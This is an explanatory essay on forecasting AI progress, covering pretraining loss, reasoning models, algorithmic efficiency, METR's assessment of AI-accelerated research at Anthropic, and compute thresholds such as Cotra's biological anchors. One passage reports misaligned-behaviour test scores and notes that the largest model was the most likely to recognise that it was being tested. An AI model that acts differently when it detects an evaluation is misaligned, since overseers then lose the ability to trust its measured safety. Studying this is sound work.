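Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, so a Claude model's loss of 0.279 can't be compared with GPT-4o's 0.904. The index scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

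GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run than GPT-4o, had a loss 0.028 lower and scored ten points higher. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points higher, with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI's public index also puts o3 above GPT-4.5, at 146.8 points to 137.2 with uncertainty intervals that don't overlap, so the result isn't specific to Anthropic's version of the index.

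Loss predicts scores better among models from the same company and period. 机器之心 gives both a loss and a score for seven Claude models from June to November 2026. The models with lower loss scored higher, except that an unreleased model from August scored slightly below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. These models probably had similar training after pretraining, but all of Anthropic's methods were improving during those months, so the lower loss may not have caused the higher scores.

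### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning. A model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model learns to plan, check its work and try again after a mistake. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it can't reflect what the model learns during reinforcement learning.

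This stage also uses training compute, but at first it used so little that a model's scores could rise a lot while its total compute barely changed.

It also taught models to make better use of compute while answering. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, while 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 10¹⁶. With a hundred times the compute, the model can solve a much harder problem, but none of this counts as training compute.

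A model can also attempt the same problem repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make it almost certain. Repeated attempts help only if the model, or a separate program, can identify the correct answer. Code and formal proofs are well suited to this kind of checking, but business plans are not.

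Returns to compute diminish quickly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes benchmark scores that rise roughly in a straight line between about 20% and 80% on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Each further percentage point in that range requires multiplying compute by about the same factor, so the compute needed grows exponentially.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measures how much open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve without any change in loss. He estimates that models with the same base perplexity gained ECI points 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was nearly the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other training data. He isn't sure that it applies to closed models. If it does, roughly half of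 recent progress has come from outside pretraining. Compute doesn't explain all of the other half, since better algorithms and data also lower the loss.

Reinforcement learning and generating long answers also use compute. A count that included them would be more informative than training compute alone, and might restore the relationship between compute and capability. But the four-to-five-fold growth rate comes from training runs that consisted almost entirely of pretraining. A forecaster would need new growth rates for the other kinds of compute, and a new estimate of how much each improves capability.

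### Loss as a measure of progress

Pachocki considers loss the best single measure of progress, though he knows it doesn't register improvements in reasoning. In his view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later techniques mostly draw them out. Loss has also remained informative, whereas the benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4 because models had nearly reached the maximum score. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, so a sharp drop could warn them of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

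He therefore proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Zvi notes that Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, so companies can compare models when they share the data and the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens.

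Comparisons of loss per token can mislead when models use different tokenisers. Some commentators worry that OpenAI's curve doesn't correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when the model predicts the text equally well. Models would then have improved somewhat after GPT-4, even though the curve is flat there.

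Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and objects mainly to using it as a limit. A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. It would also be easy to evade because of Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to change the measurement without changing what it stands for. A developer could make the loss look worse by changing the last part of pretraining or the format of the text, with little effect on the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this.

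His other objection is that limits on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, while Fable 5.2, the largest, scored lower, at 2.67. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

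Despite their dispute, neither man proposes to track capability by training compute alone. Kaplan thinks that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of capability than loss, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

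### The accelerations of 2024 and 2026

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, as it would have if compute drove capability at a fixed rate.

Compute did not grow faster at that time. The largest training runs grew about 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Among the most capable models, compute grew even more slowly. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which the leading laboratories had released small models that performed surprisingly well, but no large ones that were dramatically better.

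Large models may still have contributed indirectly. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus successfully but used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Sonnet's own training total would not include the compute used for Opus.

The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

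The bend in the fitted line in April 2024 comes slightly too early to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which were released that September. But a jump in the data can make a fitted line bend before the jump occurs. The best ECI score was 132.3 in May 2024, 136.4 in September with o1-mini and 142.3 in December with o1, so most of that year's rise came with the reasoning models.

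The pattern also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the acceleration of 2024 happened only at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. People have attributed this to AI research tools, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The data are sparse, but two similar speed-ups a year apart fit that explanation well.

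If it is right, some of the faster growth may be temporary, because the compute used for reinforcement learning cannot grow faster than total training compute for long. A forecaster who extends 15 points a year indefinitely assumes that developers will find other improvements to replace the temporary part.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the company's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The Chinchilla formula predicts that steady compute growth will reduce the loss by less each year, so such growth cannot explain the acceleration under that formula. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment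 in compute, and less to AI's help with research.

Nobody can tell from the curve how much extra compute OpenAI used, because the floor for its test data is unknown. The loss fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. As an illustration, if methods stayed the same and the exponent of −0.154 applied to OpenAI's code, that drop would require about 3 times the compute with a floor of 0, 17 times with a floor of 0.5, and 2,400 times with a floor of 0.7.

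The ECI showed no matching acceleration in 2026, and neither did METR's own capability index. Researchers at METR offer a hypothesis to explain this in an unfinished research note, which Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. Because both indexes let models write long answers, scores can rise quickly while loss stays flat, as they did in 2024, and a later fall in loss need not make scores rise faster.

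Anthropic's unreleased models may be an exception. They rose from 175.8 points on AECI in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, several times faster than 15 points a year. But these scores cover only three models on one company's internal scale, which is too little evidence to establish a new trend.

### Why a steady line gives no distance to superintelligence

Even if the best ECI score kept rising in a straight line, the trend would not give a date for superintelligence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and at 15 points a year the best model would score about 229 in late 2030. No one has established which score, if any, corresponds to superintelligence.

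The scale comes from a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the expected score is 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. These gains count as equal steps in capability because of the curve Epoch AI chose, and a different curve could make a straight trend bend. A model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no finite capability estimate, so the index would need harder tests to measure further progress.

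Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence can be measured on a single scale with equal units. Scaling laws don't show this either. If intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of reducible loss, it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but only because of the definition.

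A single score also hides weaknesses. A model can raise its index score by improving only at mathematics and programming, while superintelligence would require far broader ability. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmark designers prefer these tasks because they can be graded automatically. The index may therefore rise faster than ability at work that is harder to grade.

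METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem of arbitrary units. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a human takes. Its growth rate is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

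Performance in ordinary work may differ even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. People may give AI different tasks as it improves, so the internal figures don't measure a fixed set of tasks either.

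METR reports that time horizons are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The difficulty grows as models approach superintelligence, because calculating a time horizon requires a human completion time for each task. Researchers can time an expert on a four-hour bug fix and estimate the time for a team project that would take about a year, but they have no human completion time for a problem that no human has solved.

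## Algorithmic progress and whether it depends on compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a fixed level of performance and tracking how much compute a model needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, better methods had cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 44, or about 1.7× a year. The paper concluded that in well-funded areas of AI, the gains from better algorithms were about as large as those that once came from Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips.

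Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in a single measure by multiplying the compute used in a training run by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers set algorithmic efficiency to 1 in a reference year. If efficiency then triples each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years later counts as 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

Separating the two factors is hard because both have grown exponentially over the same years. Suppose a model's score rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Then

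yearly rise in score = slope × (orders of magnitude gained from compute + orders of magnitude gained from algorithms)

The best scores by year show only the combined effect of more compute and better algorithms. Large returns to compute with slow algorithmic progress would produce the same scores as small returns with fast progress. To separate these effects, researchers need models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, or models from different years with similar compute. Frontier developers publish few of either kind.

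### Estimates from 3× to 6× a year

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to about a third each year. They measured performance by how well models predicted text, so their estimate leaves out most of the gains since then from reinforcement learning.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got a similar figure from METR's time horizons, which do reflect post-training. They compared models of different sizes in the same family and estimated that ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They then calculated how much of the historical growth in time horizons could come from compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was 3.5× a year, but the 95% interval runs from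 1.9× to 37×.

The interval is wide partly because the answer depends on how fast time horizons have grown. With a doubling time of seven months and compute growth of 4.2× a year, the calculation gives algorithmic progress of about 3.3× a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, finds that horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months among models released since 2024. With that doubling time, the calculation gives 45× a year.

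In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines benchmarks in the same way as the ECI. A year later, Kaplan went further, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

Anthropic's disclosure about training compute makes it plausible that most growth in effective compute has come from algorithms. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026 used five times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier. Over the same period, algorithms would have become 47 times as efficient if they improved 3× a year, and about 530 times as efficient if they improved 6× a year. Algorithms would then account for 70–80% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

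These rates have a large effect on timelines. The table gives the number of years it would take effective compute to grow a million-fold.

| Algorithmic progress | Compute grows 4.5× a year | Compute grows 1.4× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 41 | Never |
| 3× a year | 5.3 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| 6× a year | 4.2 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

If algorithms keep improving 6× a year, a severe slowdown in compute growth delays the million-fold increase by only about two years. The table assumes the two rates are independent, but developers need compute to find better algorithms and sometimes to benefit from them.

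### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the improvements that developers have made to pretraining. Most had small effects that were the same at every scale. Together they raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, roughly 10% of the total gain at 2023 compute levels.

Two other changes accounted for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both help more as compute increases. The first replaced LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer. The second replaced Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with the Chinchilla rule. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating the effects of both changes to larger models.

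Suppose that a new method is 4 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP it is 128 times as efficient. A university with a small cluster and a company with a large one would report very different rates of algorithmic progress from the same invention. If the company's compute grows 4.5× a year, its measured efficiency rises about 1.6× a year without any new invention, and this part of the gain stops when compute stops growing.

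Most of the algorithmic progress came from two events five years apart, which makes the historical rate less reliable as a forecast. This finding covers only pretraining, however, and reinforcement learning has produced large gains since 2023.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 innovations, and found that about half would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. This suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop research, but the count doesn't measure how valuable the innovations were. The half that would still have been possible could consist mostly of the small improvements that together account for a tenth of the gain.

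Effective compute hides such differences because it reduces every improvement to one number. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, lists this as a weakness of the measure. It also notes that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. A method that lets a small model match last year's best model might do little for the largest model. *GATE* uses effective compute anyway, on the grounds that algorithmic progress is clearly important and that leading laboratories also plan with it.

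### A model in which experiments set the pace

Whitfill and colleagues assume that research progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E compute for experiments and A algorithmic efficiency. The time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experiments and on how far research has already progressed:

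dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × Eᵏʹ, where the exponent kʹ is usually written λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If compute for experiments grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a constant value. For the ratio to stay constant, its top and bottom must grow equally fast, so

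growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

All growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving a rate of 4× a year gives 2× a year. If γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Suppose, finally, that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, which grows at rate *g*. Both C and E then also grow at rate *g*, and substituting gives

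growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve that of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same methods. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight upward line for each family, with the same slope in both.

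Whitfill and colleagues allowed each model family and benchmark its own starting level, and found that a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, since it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. The analysis also tests only the link between compute and time horizon, not the more controversial assumption that experiments determine algorithmic progress.

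### The forecast of a seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep rising at their past rate. In their forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute growth continued. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them would happen after the slowdown.

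When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, their estimated delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model rules out a software-driven takeoff by assumption. In such a takeoff, AI systems would improve algorithms, the better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, and progress would accelerate without more chips. In the main version of the model, labour has no effect on progress, so a million brilliant AI researchers would achieve no more than the present staff. The forecast therefore applies only as long as experiments are the main constraint.

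### How far AI labour can replace experiments

In the rival model, AI labour can increase algorithmic efficiency. The result depends mainly on how well labour can replace compute in experiments. More or better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and learn more from small tests. But some questions may be answerable only by training a large model.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula, with labour L and experimental compute E both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight, is

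research effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

When σ is 0, researchers need labour and compute in fixed proportions, so additional labour alone has no effect. When σ is 0.5, additional labour helps, but even an unlimited amount can only double research effort. At 0.8, the limit is a 16-fold increase. At 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, √(L × E), and there is no limit. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort.

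Even without a limit, progress doesn't necessarily accelerate, because ideas also get harder to find. In the version of their model that includes labour, Whitfill and colleagues use the Cobb–Douglas form with a weight of about 0.67 on labour and λ/β of about 0.95, both estimated for OpenAI. Suppose that AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and AI labour grows as a power *n* of algorithmic efficiency. Progress then speeds up over time only if

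*n* > 1 ÷ (0.67 × 0.95) ≈ 1.6

Each doubling of efficiency must therefore triple the amount of AI labour. Some of the increase could come from running more copies on the same chips, and some from each copy being a better researcher. This threshold is very uncertain because the parameters come from a time when people did the research.

Until 2026 there was little direct evidence on whether AI labour could speed up progress. The best evidence now comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic.

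### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much its own AI was accelerating its research and development (R&D). They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR conducted about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) METR submitted a report of about 100 pages.

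Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

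METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3× or as high as 3×. The main published evidence is the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a similar result, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

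METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, a figure METR considers very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted, and the public evidence for it is thin. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive,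 twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR found no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

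It also lists reasons why its main estimate could be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German translation. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a program can check, and because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further, or if the index misses some of the models' practical effects.

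### Other explanations for the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks METR's chart could show a jump rather than a lasting change in speed. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026) redrew the same chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits the data well.

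The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is reasonable, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning late, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, and that no one credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration. If AI research tools had caused a second acceleration on top of reinforcement learning, one might expect a company to be moving four times as fast as in 2023.

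This explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR agrees that other causes were important then. It explains late 2026 less well, because the gain from adopting a new method should fade once a company has caught up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they are less likely to have read it into the data. The public evidence supports some speed-up, probably between 1.4× and 2×, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends on trusting METR's judgement.

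The exact figure also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. When METR analysed the company's private numbers, it got 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

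### What a doubling implies about bottlenecks

In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress speeds up only if compute grows faster. If METR is right, the pace of progress doubled although training compute did not grow any faster, so the model no longer describes Anthropic. The model could still hold if compute for experiments, which research in the model depends on, grew faster than compute for training. But METR saw Anthropic's internal data and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

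Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports evidence that already fit the model poorly: time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, although compute growth had not accelerated. The forecast of a four-to-seven-year delay is therefore best read as an estimate that assumes AI contributes little to research. Any contribution from AI would shorten the delay.

The doubling is also evidence about σ. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers must have become much more than twice as productive, because labour is only one of the inputs to progress. Suppose compute used to grow 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 6×, so effective compute grew 27×. Doubling that speed means two years of progress in one, or 27² ≈ 730×. Compute still grows only 4.5×, so algorithmic efficiency must grow 162×, which in orders of magnitude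 is 2.8 times as fast as before.

The table repeats this calculation for other overall speed-ups and uses the research-effort formula to show how much labour each would require. The figures assume that AI labour caused the whole speed-up, and they ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed if σ = 1 | Labour needed if σ = 0.8 | Labour needed if σ = 0.5 |
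|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.4× | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| 1.4× | 1.7× | 3.0× | 3.3× | 6.6× |
| 2× | 2.8× | 8.1× | 12× | Impossible |
| 3× | 4.7× | 22× | 60× | Impossible |

Cotra uses σ = 1 and gets about 4× to 9×. She then raises her estimate to about 10×, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. She notes that this is close to the 12× that employees reported, but METR puts little weight on the polls, so the match may be a coincidence.

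Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes additional labour almost useless. The table supports this if progress did double, since no amount of labour could achieve that with σ at 0.5. But a σ of 0.5 is still possible with Ord's figure of 1.4×, so the lower end of METR's own range is compatible with a severe bottleneck.

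Even if the doubling were real, a bottleneck could still appear later. With σ at 0.8, Anthropic would be well below the 16-fold limit on research effort, but each further gain would take more labour than the last. Davidson considers this kind of bottleneck the most plausible. He adds that progress could also slow if many new algorithms work only at larger scales, although METR found no approaching limit, which is some evidence against that.

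METR's findings convinced him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but made him only moderately more inclined to expect that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks that could still go either way. Without such acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

Even the cautious reading is important for a forecast based on compute. If AI labour can double the speed of progress while compute grows at its usual rate, the growth rate of compute no longer determines the growth rate of capability. Compute still matters because it runs both the AI researchers and their experiments. A METR employee quoted by Zvi says that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than the absolute amount of compute.

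### The effect of delaying one training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In its median estimate, dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, about 5–7% of the length of the delay.

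The effect can be so small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms with the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. A delay would have a much larger effect if it also stopped experiments or the use of AI in research. Anthropic has promised that, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

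techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify the delay, since Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the old date and the new one. The company also decides for itself which projects count as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. The estimate of two to three days is likewise a result from a forecasting model, and it takes the announced delay at face value.

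## How much compute superintelligence would need

A growth rate gives a date only when a forecaster adds a threshold, the amount of training compute at which superintelligence becomes possible. The calculation is short. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and came out in July 2025. If the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a threshold T after

years = log(T ÷ (5 × 10²⁶)) ÷ log *g*

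| Threshold in FLOP | At 4.5× a year | At 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 2.0 years (mid-2027) | 3.3 years (late 2028) |
| 10³⁰ | 5.1 years (mid-2030) | 8.3 years (late 2033) |
| 10³⁵ | 12.7 years (early 2038) | 20.9 years (mid-2046) |

The lower rate, 2.5× a year, is roughly how fast the computing power of new AI chips has grown since 2024. A slowdown from 4.5× to 2.5× would delay a 10³⁰ FLOP training run by a little over three years. Raising the threshold from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP adds almost eight years at the faster rate and more than twelve at the slower one.

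The timeline depends more on how much compute superintelligence needs than on whether training compute grows 4× or 5× a year. Growth of 5× instead of 4× would bring 10³⁰ FLOP nine months sooner, while each order of magnitude added to the compute needed would delay reaching it by 18 months. Published estimates of the compute needed differ by more than ten orders of magnitude.

All these dates assume that training compute has kept growing since Grok 4. If nobody has trained a larger model since then, the dates are already 17 months too early.

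### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate a compute threshold while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She estimated it for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such system existed, so she used the human brain as a guide. Scott Alexander summarizes the steps in *Biological Anchors* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

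Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on about one signal per second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one operation, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Cotra assumed that an AI system would be ten times less efficient and so would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At about ten operations per parameter per second, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3.

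She then used trends from existing models to estimate how much compute it would take to train a network of that size. The estimate depends on the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before its performance can be judged. A slot machine player sees the result in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Longer horizons increase the compute needed for each training example.

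| Anchor | What it measures | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain running from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours | 10³³ |
| Long horizon | The same network with feedback after years | 10³⁶ |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | Far above 10³⁶ |

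A sixth anchor takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. The raw figure for the lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence. Training Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute without transforming the economy, so the raw figure is too low for current methods. Cotra had expected this, and her model used about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor.

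According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then lowered each compute requirement over time to account for better algorithms. She compared these requirements with the compute a developer could afford, which depended on chip prices, the size of the economy and the share of it that developers would spend on training.

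Combining the two sides gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were very much in flux.

### Why the 2052 median now looks late

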